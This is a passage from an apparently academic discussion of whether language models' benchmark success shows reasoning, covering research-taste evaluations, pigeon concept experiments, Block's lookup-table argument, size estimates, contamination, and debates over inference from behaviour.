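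Loru and colleagues conclude that the models rely on word associations and statistical patterns, whereas people deliberate. The results with web addresses give some support to the claim about models, at least for the fairly small or old ones they tested. But a person who knows a newspaper's reputation can also judge it by its name, and a reputation is evidence. The claim about people has weaker support, because the experiment did not measure deliberation and the volunteers agreed with the experts about as often as if they had guessed. The programs, rather than the volunteers, favoured a criterion that professional fact-checkers use. Both groups also ranked the criteria before they opened any site, so the rankings may not reflect what determined their verdicts. The programs did better than the volunteers if good judgement means agreeing with experts, but the experiment does not establish that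 either group showed good judgement in the sense of weighing what a site contains.

The choice of answer key matters just as much for research taste, the ability to tell which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between proposals for AI safety research and scored the models by their agreement with experienced researchers. To get a usable key, it had the researchers discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, and kept only the judgements they felt strongly about. On the resulting 92 pairs, the paper estimates that human researchers agree 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 scored 60%.

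Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, used journals' publication decisions as the measure of research quality. Eleven leading models had to judge which of four quality tiers each management research pitch belonged to. Their average accuracy was 31%, barely better than chance. Models trained on past publication decisions did better, but they may have learned either what makes research good or only what editors like, and comparing their answers with those decisions can't show which.

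*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores research judgement by its results. The model being tested gets a research problem, such as selecting training data for a language model, and describes an experiment in words. A second model, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. The first model then decides what to try next, and this continues for up to 40 hours of computing on a single processor. The final score comes from test data that the model never sees. Jaffe and Sherburn also had 24 human experts work under the same conditions, with at least two on each of the eight problems, and used the best attempt on each problem as the standard.

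The main measure is the computing time the best expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed, so a result of 2 means the model took half as long. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. If good judgement means making choices that turn out well, Opus 5.5 had better judgement on these problems than the experts, regardless of how it made them.

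Jaffe and Sherburn nevertheless noticed differences in method. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for such variation. Anyone who regards this caution as part of good judgement will rate Fable 5.1's judgement lower, whatever its final score. Jaffe and Sherburn also examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the research literature, but they found none in the experts' submissions either.

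Scoring by results has its own limits. After each experiment in TasteVal, the model gets a score on data similar to the final test, which gives it something close to an answer key. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld these scores on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's average fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the experts had seen their scores. But people need judgement most where such feedback is missing. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems whose results are quick to check, and did not test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving.

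The low score on TASTE and the high score on TasteVal are compatible because they come from different models doing different tasks. A researcher can agree with colleagues about proposals but choose poor experiments, or the reverse.

### Sorting pictures and grasping a concept

Someone who has the concept of a person can sort pictures that contain people from pictures that don't. Pigeons can do this too, so if sorting is enough, they have the concept. Someone who has the concept can also apply it in settings unlike any they learned it from, such as by recognising a person in a stick drawing.

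In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland showed hungry pigeons 80 colour slides of varied scenes, half of which included people. The pigeons got grain for pecking at a slide only if it showed a person. *Picture-object recognition in pigeons*, by Delius, Emmerton and colleagues, reports that after about 700 trials the birds were pecking more at the slides with people. They immediately showed the same preference with 80 new slides, so they had not just memorised the old ones.

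Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976), in *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, extended this to trees, water and one particular woman, photographed on and off for about a year. To block easy solutions, they included many pictures without water that showed something shiny, smooth or blue, and they did not count snow or ice as water. Most of the birds in the tree experiment correctly rejected pictures of celery and of a vine on a cement wall. In sessions with only new pictures, the researchers estimated how likely a bird was to peck faster at a picture with the target than at one without it. Guessing would give 50%. The average was 85% for trees and 79% for both water and the woman, about the same as in training.

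By the sorting definition, a behaviour-only test had measured grasp of a concept. Herrnstein and colleagues spoke of concepts and thought the birds' principles of classification came close to human ones "at least in complexity". Delius and colleagues object that, strictly speaking, the birds had only learned that some pictures were worth pecking. Nobody knew which features of the pictures the birds were using.

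A 1984 experiment by Greene supports this objection. Pigeons that could pick out pictures of people relied mostly on unidentified features of the background. Photographs of people probably differ from other photographs in many ways, and new photographs from the same source will differ in the same ways. Success on new items therefore rules out memorising the items but not using shortcuts. In 1987 Edwards and Honig used pairs of pictures with identical backgrounds, one with a person and one without. Their pigeons learned to go by the person, so pigeons could evidently use the right feature, though ordinary slides had not required them to.

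Another experiment that Delius and colleagues describe comes closer to testing an abstraction. In 1988 Wright and colleagues showed pigeons a cartoon picture, such as a bee, followed by two more pictures, and rewarded them for pecking the one that matched the first. Birds trained with 152 pictures took about 6,500 trials to get 75% right, while birds trained with only two pictures took about 1,200. Both groups then had to match pictures they had never seen. The birds trained with 152 pictures got 80% right and the others got 55%, where guessing gives 50%. Only the birds with varied training had learned to respond to sameness itself, although the others had reached the same training score sooner.

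Applying a concept in new settings might also mean transferring it from pictures to real objects. Delius and colleagues conclude that pigeons can do this for crude distinctions but usually fail at finer ones. These failures are hard to interpret because photographs and screens suit human eyes, and a picture may look quite unlike the real object to a bird. A pigeon might therefore have the concept but not see that the picture depicts anything.

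Tests of concepts in AI systems have the same ambiguity. Melanie Mitchell's group gave models grid puzzles, each based on one basic concept, such as inside and outside. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* reports that models sometimes produced a correct grid but stated an unintended rule, and that some of these rules fitted every example without capturing the concept. If those rules describe how the models found their answers, the models had grasped the concept only in the weaker sense, like Greene's pigeons. To test for the stronger sense, a puzzle designer would have to make sure that only the concept leads to the right answer, as Edwards and Honig did with their paired photographs.

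## Whether identical behaviour can come from a system that does not reason

The American philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no set of test items could guarantee that only a system that reasons would pass, even if the test designer kept ruling out shortcuts as Edwards and Honig did. He described an imaginary machine that would respond sensibly to anything anyone typed, although it only looked up replies that people had written in advance.

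He called his position psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than others, so his argument applies directly to claims about reasoning.

### From passing a test to having a capacity

Block criticised a behaviourist definition of intelligence based on the Turing test. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Turing claimed only that passing would give good grounds for thinking a machine intelligent. Block argued against the stronger claim that the right behaviour is enough to make a system intelligent.

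Block first improved the behaviourist definition of intelligence, so that his machine would refute the best version of it. If being intelligent means passing the test, nobody can say that an intelligent machine failed because of a fault, or that a stupid one passed by luck. Defining intelligence as a disposition, or tendency, to pass solves that problem but still relies on judges, who are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA picked out key words and replied with stock phrases. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind about the father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block therefore replaced the judge's verdict with a requirement that the replies be sensible. He granted, for the sake of argument, that a behaviourist could define "sensible" without assuming what needed proving.

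His last change replaced dispositions with capacities. A paralysed person has no tendency to answer questions, and someone feigning stupidity has no tendency to answer them sensibly. Both are intelligent, and both would answer sensibly if something inside them changed, such as their muscles or their motives. He finally defined intelligence as the capacity to give a sensible series of replies to any series of remarks. That includes remarks the interrogator could have made but didn't, so a system must do far more to meet the definition than to pass any benchmark.

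### A machine with every conversation on tape

Block's argument has four premises:

1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, every system with that capacity is intelligent.
2. There are only finitely many conversations that people could type in an hour, so a large enough team could in principle list all those in which one party's replies are sensible.
3. A simple machine that searched this list would have the capacity.
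4. That machine would not be intelligent.

The capacity is therefore not sufficient for intelligence. Block also concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

The programmers list possible conversations in advance, writing the machine's replies as one particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, might give them. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its next sentence, B. The interrogator types C. The machine then finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. If the machine makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of it, and Block says the machine itself has "the intelligence of a toaster".

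Most of the dispute is about premise 4. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, Drew McDermott (2013) imagines that scientists have built a computer model of a human mind. A program then converts the model into a table that gives the same replies, so nobody has to write the replies. McDermott argues that people who would credit the original model with mental states should credit this "optimized" version with them too, and so cannot simply assume that the table lacks intelligence.

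The objection is weaker for reasoning than for mental states in general. The table does the same kind of search for an easy question as for a hard one, so the conversion to a table removes the steps that a process definition of reasoning requires. But the table does reason under an outcome definition, because it can solve any problem an interrogator has time to pose, and anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to prefer a process definition.

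Block does not require an intelligent system to work as people do. He imagines Martians who trade with humans, write for human journals and enjoy human films. In his example, psychologists discover that Martian minds work very differently from human ones. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians are unintelligent. Psychologism requires only that at least one kind of processing, such as searching a table, not count as intelligent. By the same argument, evidence that a language model solves problems differently from people would not by itself show that it doesn't reason.

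Block also compares his machine to a two-way radio. A radio gives sensible replies when an intelligent person at the other end hears each question and thinks of an answer. The programmers of Block's machine never hear the questions. Once they have filled the tapes, the machine replies without them, so unlike the radio, it has the capacity to reply sensibly itself. Without this difference, the machine would not be a counterexample to the definition.

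### Objections and replies

One objection is that Block gives "intelligent" a new meaning by adding a condition about internal processing, since people normally judge intelligence by what someone can do. Block replies with a story about a chess player called Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board, so the two are in effect playing each other. His play looks brilliant, but anyone who learns the method will stop treating it as evidence of his intelligence. They have not changed what they mean by "intelligent", because the ordinary concept already allows for misleading performances.

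The story answers the charge of redefinition, but Jones needs two live grandmasters, so it is less relevant to a machine that works alone. Block adds in a note that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident. He says it lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, admits that he cannot say what this richness is, and argues that he does not need to. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, people could reject it without having a better one. This argument is enough to refute a definition, but it gives evaluators little help with a system that is neither a person nor a lookup table.

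Another objection is that the machine depends on an arbitrary time limit. The programmers have to know the maximum length of the test, so a judge could expose the machine by continuing past it. Block replies that people have a limit too, because they die, and no human could pass a test that lasted 500 years. A critic might answer that people could go on indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never got bored. Block agrees that this is probably true, but says the critic is now distinguishing between memory, motivation and the mechanisms of language, which a behaviourist can't do in a definition of intelligence.

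The most common objection is that the machine is possible only "in principle". Block himself supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's test takes about 100 of them. That gives 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a definition of intelligence is a claim about a concept, so a counterexample only has to be logically possible. NedBlock (2010), a forum comment posted under Block's name, also calls the machine impossible but maintains that the point is conceptual.

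This reply works against anyone who defines intelligence as a capacity for certain behaviour. It does not help to assess existing systems, since none of them can be Block's machine. People give a language model a benchmark to find out what that model is doing, and for this the size of the table matters a great deal.

### How large the table would be

Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, gives figures for a more careful estimate of the number of likely hour-long conversations. People speak at about 200 words a minute, or 12,000 an hour. English has about five bits of information per word, so each extra word multiplies the number of likely texts by about 2^5, or 32. An hour of conversation therefore has about 32^12,000 likely versions, or roughly 10^18,000. At a typing speed of 40 words a minute, the number falls to about 10^3,600.

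McDermott reaches a similar figure by another route. He limits the judge to ordinary words with a few additions, and estimates that this still allows about 10^367 different messages in a single turn. Over 50 turns the total is about 10^18,350. (McDermott prints 10^17,500, but 367 times 50 is 18,350.)

The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. If every atom could store one conversation, the table for an hour of speech would need about 10^17,920 universes. The table for typing, which is smaller, would still need about 10^3,520, so the table cannot exist under any of these estimates.

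Block suggested that a lookup table of conversations might fit inside a head if matter were infinitely divisible. Shieber replies that, under current physics, a region of space can hold only a limited amount of information, however finely its matter divides. He uses a generous limit of 10^200 bits for the whole universe. A table that size could cover only about 670 bits of conversation, or roughly 140 words, which is less than a minute of speech. Even if the limit were too low by a factor of 10^1000, the table would cover no more than five minutes.

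In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber also took the speed of light into account, because a machine the size of the universe would take billions of years to fetch a reply from the far side of its memory. With this constraint, a memorising machine could sustain a conversation for at most about 27 seconds. If its memory filled a sphere with a one-mile radius, at a more realistic density of a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, the limit would be less than six seconds.

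### Two books for adding numbers

These numbers rule out the complete table but leave open what a smaller system would have to do instead. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Hector Levesque (2009) examined this question using a task simple enough to analyse completely. He was responding to the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man producing fluent Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding the language. Levesque objected that nobody knows what such a rulebook would contain, so he replaced Chinese with addition.

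Levesque imagines a person who cannot add, sitting in a room with a book. Someone passes in a list of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person has to pass back the sum. The book, Book A, has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on for all twenty numbers. The person follows the numbers to the right place and copies out the answer printed there. In Levesque's view, this person is not adding. But Book A could not exist, because it would need 10^200 entries.

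Book B is the size of a pamphlet. It contains a ten-by-ten table with the sum of every pair of single digits, and instructions for using it. The person starts with the last digit of each number and adds these twenty digits one at a time, using the table for each step. The last digit of the result becomes the last digit of the answer. The person carries the rest to the next column and continues until all ten columns are done. Levesque argues that someone who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition.

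A partial version of Book A would not work either. If it contained 10^20 of the sums, which Levesque estimated was the most anyone could then build, the chance that it would include a randomly chosen list would be about 1 in 10^180.

However, 10^20 entries would be enough for every sum of two ten-digit numbers. Someone could get all of those sums right by looking them up, and Levesque would not say that they could add. But if they used the same table as one step in a procedure for adding all twenty numbers, he would say that they were adding, in very large chunks. Whether someone is adding therefore depends on whether their procedure breaks the problem into parts and could easily extend to longer lists, not on how much they have memorised.

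Levesque concludes that any procedure of feasible size that gets these sums right must amount to addition, however strange it looks. This is convincing for addition, because every digit must be correct and a list of random numbers contains no clues to its total. He then argues that conversation in Chinese should be even harder to fake because it is much more complex. That step is less convincing, because complexity can also allow shortcuts that work most of the time. ELIZA's shortcuts kept some people talking, though they could not have produced a correct 12-digit sum.

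### From limited size to compression

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) used the table to answer people who say that no computer could ever pass the Turing test. Suppose two people would never exchange more than 10^20 bits before one was satisfied that the other was conscious. A table of all such conversations would be finite, so a program that passes is at least mathematically possible. Critics therefore have to argue either that passing would not be enough or that any program that passed would need impossible resources.

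Aaronson distinguished exponential from polynomial growth. A lookup table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, because each extra word multiplies its size. If a program's needs grow polynomially, they rise much more slowly, for example with the square of the conversation's length. Aaronson saw no compelling evidence that passing the Turing test requires exponential resources, and no prospect of proving that it does.

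Aaronson also discusses a reply that several writers had made to Searle. They said that a giant table would understand nothing, but that a compact and efficient program would be different, because people could explain its compactness only by supposing that it represented abstract concepts and could learn and reason. Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting but declines to endorse it, since it would make the difference between a mind and a mindless machine depend on a rate of growth.

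Daniel Dennett had put a similar proposal to Block, defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block answered that such a condition concerns the internal processing, so anyone who adds it has accepted psychologism. Shieber's calculation weakens this answer. If no physical object can store the table, a long enough test rules it out without anyone looking inside the machine, assuming only that the machine is smaller than the universe. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2024) suggests a simpler rule than Dennett's for the Turing test, limiting the machine's memory to within a factor of ten of a person's.

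For a language model the limit is much tighter. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits. By Shieber's figure there are about 10^15 likely ten-word messages, more than 60 for every bit in the model. A model that responds well to most of these messages cannot store a separate reply for each. It must compress, using patterns or procedures that each cover many inputs.

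*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) bases its definition on this difference. A system memorises if its description (its program and stored data) gets longer as the number of different outputs it can produce grows. It knows a subject if the description stays the same length while that number grows without limit. By this definition, a written method for multiplication knows how to multiply, but a multiplication table does not. An electronic circuit built to add numbers of a fixed length does not know addition either, because longer numbers would need more hardware, even though it gives the same answers as a general method within that length. The distinction therefore depends on what a system would do beyond any finite set of questions, though Choi thinks a large enough range is sufficient in practice.

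A compressed system does not necessarily reason. Book B is highly compressed, but it describes a fixed routine, which would not count as reasoning under Nwadike and colleagues' strict definition. Ben's one-line rule for equal percentage changes is also compressed. A system could combine thousands of such rules and still be small enough to build. Block suggested that a modest table combined with a "bag of tricks" like ELIZA's might do as well as most people in a Turing test. McDermott replied that nobody had made a realistic proposal for shrinking the table significantly without serious research on language and knowledge.

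Block also described compact systems that he thought were arguably unintelligent, such as a robot that works out a person's replies by simulating that person's psychology. According to Shieber, Block later said that such claims went too far. These systems are also doubtful examples of identical behaviour without reasoning, because an accurate simulation would have to work through the person's reasoning steps.

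Block's argument shows that behaviour does not logically entail reasoning, even when that behaviour includes everything a system would say in an hour. The arguments about size show that a real system with a vast range of correct responses cannot be a lookup table. Whether reasoning best explains such a system's success depends on what other compact methods could produce the same answers.

### A few hundred public questions

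The points above apply to systems that respond correctly to a vast range of inputs. A benchmark score covers only the items in the benchmark, and a table of answers to those is tiny. The complete text of a test with 500 public problems of about 100 words each, together with all the answers, takes up roughly 300 kilobytes. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes, nearly seven million times as much. The 10^13 bits in such a model could easily hold the test's answer key, although they are far too few for a table of all ten-word messages.

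Each additional word in a conversation multiplies the size of the table of all possible conversations by about 32, but each new problem adds only a few hundred bytes to the answer key. A benchmark ten times longer needs an answer key only ten times larger, so making a public benchmark longer does very little to rule out memorisation.

Shieber shows how a small test can support a conclusion about a vast range of inputs. Suppose a system can handle at most half of all possible inputs. A tester picks 100 of them at random and passes the system if it gets at least 75 right. Its chance of passing is below e^(−100/16), or about 1 in 500. With 1,000 inputs and the same 75% pass mark, the bound falls to about 1 in 10^27. Since a lookup table could not cover half of a vast range, a system that passes is almost certainly not a lookup table.

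The calculation holds only if the tester draws the inputs at random from the whole range and the system has no access to them beforehand. Shieber compares a test that breaks these conditions to a "cooked demo", in which the demonstrator asks only questions that the program's makers have prepared it for. The transcript looks the same as that of a fair test but is no evidence of a general capacity. A public benchmark breaks the second condition as soon as its items enter a model's training data, which is called contamination. Most benchmarks also fail to meet the first condition. GSM8K, for instance, is not a random sample of all possible problems in school mathematics.

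A model that answers millions of users' questions well clearly isn't a lookup table overall, but it could still have stored the 500 benchmark answers. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied language models that had memorised noisy examples in their training data and found that they could still generalise to clean ones. The parts of the network involved in memorising appeared to include the parts that did the general computation. A model can therefore have a general method for a type of problem and still produce a particular answer from memory.

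*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, reports that the number of facts a model can store rises in proportion to its size. So a larger model that does better on a public test may have a better method, or it may just remember more of the answers.

Testers can meet Shieber's conditions more easily when a program can generate the problems. If it produces 100 random lists of twenty ten-digit numbers to add for each new test, no feasible table will contain them, so a system that gets the sums right must be calculating. The test therefore rules out table lookup using behaviour alone. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the smaller example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 times 12 and so has no answer for 13 times 12. A test of only the smaller products could not distinguish that table from a person who can multiply.

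Random problems are harder to produce for reasoning in general, because nobody can list every reasoning problem to sample from. A tester has to choose a narrower source, such as a template for word problems or a group of writers, and the calculation applies only to problems from that source. Even fresh, secret problems may share a feature that reveals the answers, as the backgrounds did for Greene's pigeons.

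## Whether reasoning is the best explanation of success

Block's machine shows that sensible answers do not prove that a system reasons, but conclusions about hidden causes seldom rest on proof. A doctor who finds a fever, a cough and a shadow on an X-ray concludes that the patient has pneumonia, although other conditions could produce all three. The doctor is making an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the available hypothesis that best explains the evidence. In the same way, a benchmark score might support the claim that a system reasons, depending on what else could explain the score.

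### Turing and Dennett

In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and not by "the chance fall of symbols". Turing replied in 1950, as Konigsberg recounts, that by this standard the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking. Nobody can meet that standard for other people either. Yet people credit one another with thought based on what they say and do, and Turing saw no principled reason to demand more of a machine.

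Turing's reply works well against a demand for certainty, particularly about feelings. It works less well against questions about mechanism, which is easier to study from the outside. Shepard and Metzler, for example, learned something about how people compare rotated objects without access to those people's experience. So we can accept behaviour as evidence, for the reason Turing gave, and still investigate what produced it.

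The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further, arguing that talk of mental states is justified by how well it predicts behaviour. Someone playing against a chess program will predict its moves far better by supposing that it wants to protect its queen than by tracing its circuits. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, apply this view to AI. They argue that people attribute understanding to one another because it lets them predict what others will do while ignoring a great deal of complicated machinery. They would therefore ask when it is reasonable to treat a language model as if it understands, instead of whether it "really" does.

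This is a strict test because the predictions have to hold for new cases. Someone who credits Ben with reasoning about percentages will mispredict his answers as soon as the rise and the cut differ. Dennett's approach nearly settles the question under an outcome definition of reasoning, since a system that keeps behaving like a reasoner on new problems is one. Under a process definition, reasoning is only one possible explanation of the successful predictions.

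### The argument from accumulated evidence

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) is the best-known recent case for relying on behaviour. It concludes that current language models have general intelligence, at least to the extent that individual people do. General intelligence here means broad competence in areas such as mathematics, language and practical matters, with depth in each. This is a larger claim than that the models can reason, but the arguments for both have the same form.

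Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the central step of Chen and colleagues' argument. People judge each other's intelligence by inferring understanding from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. No single test is decisive, but "evidence accumulates". Chen and colleagues think fairness requires judging machines the same way, unless someone can point to a difference that matters.

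Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes for the University of California. The lowest, the Turing-test level, calls for basic literacy and adequate conversation. Johnson mentions an experiment from March 2025 in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the humans. The expert tier calls for gold-medal results at olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier calls for revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues hold that models have reached the first two tiers and that few people ever reach the third.

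Much of the article answers critics who think language models are the wrong kind of system to be intelligent. Some critics object that the models lack a body. Chen and colleagues reply that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence. Other critics object that models need far more data than children do. The reply is that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one. Critics also object that models have no internal model of the world, and Chen and colleagues answer that having one requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different.

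The answer about world models is the weakest of these. Critics who say a system lacks a world model usually mean that it lacks some internal structure, and correct answers to "what if" questions are only evidence of that structure. Ali Hasan, commenting on Daily Nous, notes that the answer conflicts with Searle's Chinese room argument, which it does not address. The chess comparison is sound with respect to skill, but the amount of training still matters because more training makes contamination more likely.

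Critics call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they only recombine patterns from their training data. On Johnson's account, this objection implies that models must fail on truly new problems. It is therefore testable, and every success on such a problem counts against it.

### Whether fragile success counts

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that Chen and colleagues have mistaken an increasingly good approximation of intelligence for intelligence itself. They say the term "artificial general intelligence" originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, and that high scores on fixed sets of tasks do not establish such competence. Developers now train models on benchmarks, or on artificial data much like them, and the models do worse in settings that differ only slightly. In one set of medical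 tests, models still answered accurately when key information was missing, which suggests that they had not been using it. The models also became unstable after minor changes. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that automation through AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in ten years.

Their other argument is that similar behaviour can come from very different processes, as with the pigeons that sorted photographs and, in their view, the models that rated news sites. They conclude that similar behaviour alone gives "no insight" into whether a system's processes support judgement, error correction or reliable generalisation.

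The evidence of fragility is a serious reply, because it challenges the claim that models are broadly competent. It also needs regular updating, since results like these apply to the models that researchers tested. The productivity estimate is less relevant, because firms can fail to profit from a capable worker for many reasons, including cost, regulation and poor management.

The claim that behaviour gives no insight into reasoning is too strong, since the paper's own evidence of poor generalisation is behavioural. If a wrong answer to an altered question is evidence against an ability, a right answer must be at least weak evidence for it.

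### Whether only one of them is a black box

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, rejects the comparison between people and models altogether. Chen and colleagues treat both as black boxes and judge them by their outputs. Vannacci argues that only the human mind is a black box, because nobody fully understands how it works and there is no rival to intelligence as an explanation of human behaviour. Engineers built language models and know that they operate by the statistical optimisation of token prediction. In Vannacci's view, this principle is enough to explain what the models do without adding understanding or intelligence. To establish artificial general intelligence, someone would have to show behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

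Token prediction is equally compatible with working an answer out and with remembering it. Vannacci accepts that the steps behind a particular answer are hard to retrace, but the claim that a model reasons is about those steps. Van Dijk and colleagues make a related point with an example from grammar. Language models are not trained to sort sentences into nested phrases, but researchers have found that they represent sentences this way internally, apparently because it helps them predict words.

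Vannacci's condition for artificial intelligence is also impossible for any physical system to meet. If neuroscientists one day explained every human action by the firing of nerve cells, a known mechanism would fully account for people's behaviour, but that would not show that people had never reasoned. Likewise, a calculator still adds even if we can fully explain what its transistors do. The letter is still right that what people know about how models were made suggests rival explanations of their success, such as recall of training text, that hardly arise for a human candidate.

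Konigsberg's argument relies on that kind of background knowledge. When someone reports a pain, the listener also knows that the speaker has a nervous system, grew up learning what pain is, and belongs to a species in which pain helps survival. Each fact independently supports the conclusion that the report reflects an inner state. A machine's report lacks this support, so Konigsberg thinks Turing was wrong to treat the two cases alike.

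The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes the same objection to Chen and colleagues in a comment on Daily Nous, framing it in terms of inference to the best explanation. Such an inference must use all the available evidence, including the fact that a human produced an answer without a phone. Maudlin compares this to buying an apple. A quick look is normally enough to tell that it grew on a tree, but not for a buyer who knows that many people have been making convincing imitations. Maudlin would trust the same behaviour more from a silicon-based alien, since the alien would presumably have evolved rather than been built by a team of engineers.

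This is the best of the replies, and it corrects Chen and colleagues' call for equal treatment. The same answers can be strong evidence about a person and weak evidence about a machine without any prejudice on the examiner's part. But the fruit buyer who has heard about the imitations can still smell the apple, or keep it for a month to see whether it rots. Konigsberg's example of pain also concerns experience, where shared biology matters a great deal. For reasoning, the most useful background facts are about which other methods a system could have used. Developers can supply many of these facts, such as what the training data contained and when they collected it.

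Another commenter asked Maudlin whether any performance, however good, would be enough by itself. Maudlin said no, citing the lookup table, and added that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce generally good outputs without being larger than the universe. This argument assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

### A rule against trusting behaviour

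People readily see minds where there are none, as ELIZA's users did. *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) examines a rule that would guard against this error. Under this rule, success on a behavioural test is no evidence of a cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to think the system has it. Rushing finds that several critics of AI rely on the rule. For the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, the theoretical reason would be symbol grounding, a connection between words and the things they refer to. For Marcus, it would be a certain kind of structured internal representation.

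On one reading of the rule, success never raises the probability that a system has the ability, while failure always lowers it. Rushing dismisses this reading as incoherent. A tester who knows beforehand that failure would lower their confidence and success would leave it unchanged expects, on average, to become less confident, so they should lower their confidence before running the test. Quattrociocchi and colleagues face this problem when they say that behaviour gives "no insight" but also treat failures as evidence.

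Rushing therefore gives the rule a more careful form. Take understanding language as the ability and grounding as the theoretical feature. The rule then makes four claims:

1. If nothing is known about grounding, passing the test does not change the probability that a system understands.
2. Among systems with grounding, passing raises that probability.
3. Among systems without grounding, failing lowers it.
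4. A system that passes is more likely to understand if it also has grounding.

Although each claim sounds cautious, Rushing proves that together they imply the absurd conclusion that a system that fails the test is more likely to have grounding than one that passes.

To see how this happens, take some invented numbers. Suppose that, among systems with grounding, 80% of those that pass understand language and 60% of those that fail do. Without grounding, the figures are 20% and 10%. In both groups, systems that pass are more likely to understand language. But Claim 1 requires the overall figure to be the same for passes and failures, say 40%. For both averages to be 40%, one third of the systems that pass and 60% of those that fail must have grounding. Failing would then be evidence of grounding, even for an object, such as a dustbin, that doesn't answer questions.

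A defender could retreat to saying that success is very weak evidence. Let H be the hypothesis that the system has the ability, E the event that it passes, and ε the small amount by which passing raises the probability of H. It follows that

P(H | E) − P(H | not E) = ε / P(not E).

The left side is the difference between a tester's confidence after a pass and after a failure. Suppose ε is one percentage point. If the tester had thought a pass 10% likely, the difference is 0.01/0.9, or about 1.1 points. Either result then barely changes the tester's confidence, and Rushing shows that the absurdity returns in most such cases. If the tester had thought a pass 98% likely, the difference is 0.01/0.02, or 50 points, which avoids the absurdity. But Rushing considers this option no better, because it requires treating sophisticated behaviour as common in the world.

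That last step is open to challenge, because the probability in the formula concerns one system taking one test, not how often things in general solve equations. A tester who gives a leading model a familiar set of school problems should expect it to pass, whether it reasons or not. The tester would then learn very little from a pass, while a failure would be surprising and worth investigating. The weaker rule is right about tests like this but not about all behaviour, since some successes are very hard to explain without the ability.

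### The same score on two tests

Rushing suggests that evaluators instead compare causal explanations of a system's behaviour and adjust their confidence in each according to how well it predicted what happened. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the adjustment. The numbers in the following example are invented.

An examiner thinks a model is equally likely to solve word problems by reasoning or by relying on memory and shortcuts. The model then scores 95% on a test. The examiner estimates that a model that reasons would have a 90% chance of scoring that high. If the test has been public for years, a model that doesn't reason might have a 60% chance. Out of 1,000 such models, 500 would reason, and 450 of those would get the score. Of the 500 that don't reason, 300 would get it. So 450 of the 750 high scorers would reason, and the examiner's confidence that the model reasons rises only from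 50% to 60%.

Now suppose that the problems are new and their writers have removed every known shortcut, so that a model that doesn't reason has only a 1% chance of the same score. Only 5 of the 500 models that don't reason would get it. Of the 455 high scorers, 450 reason, so the examiner's confidence rises to 99%. The confidence of a sceptic who starts at 10% also differs greatly between the two cases.

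| Confidence before the test | After 95% on the public test | After 95% on the new test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 99% |
| 10% | 14% | 91% |

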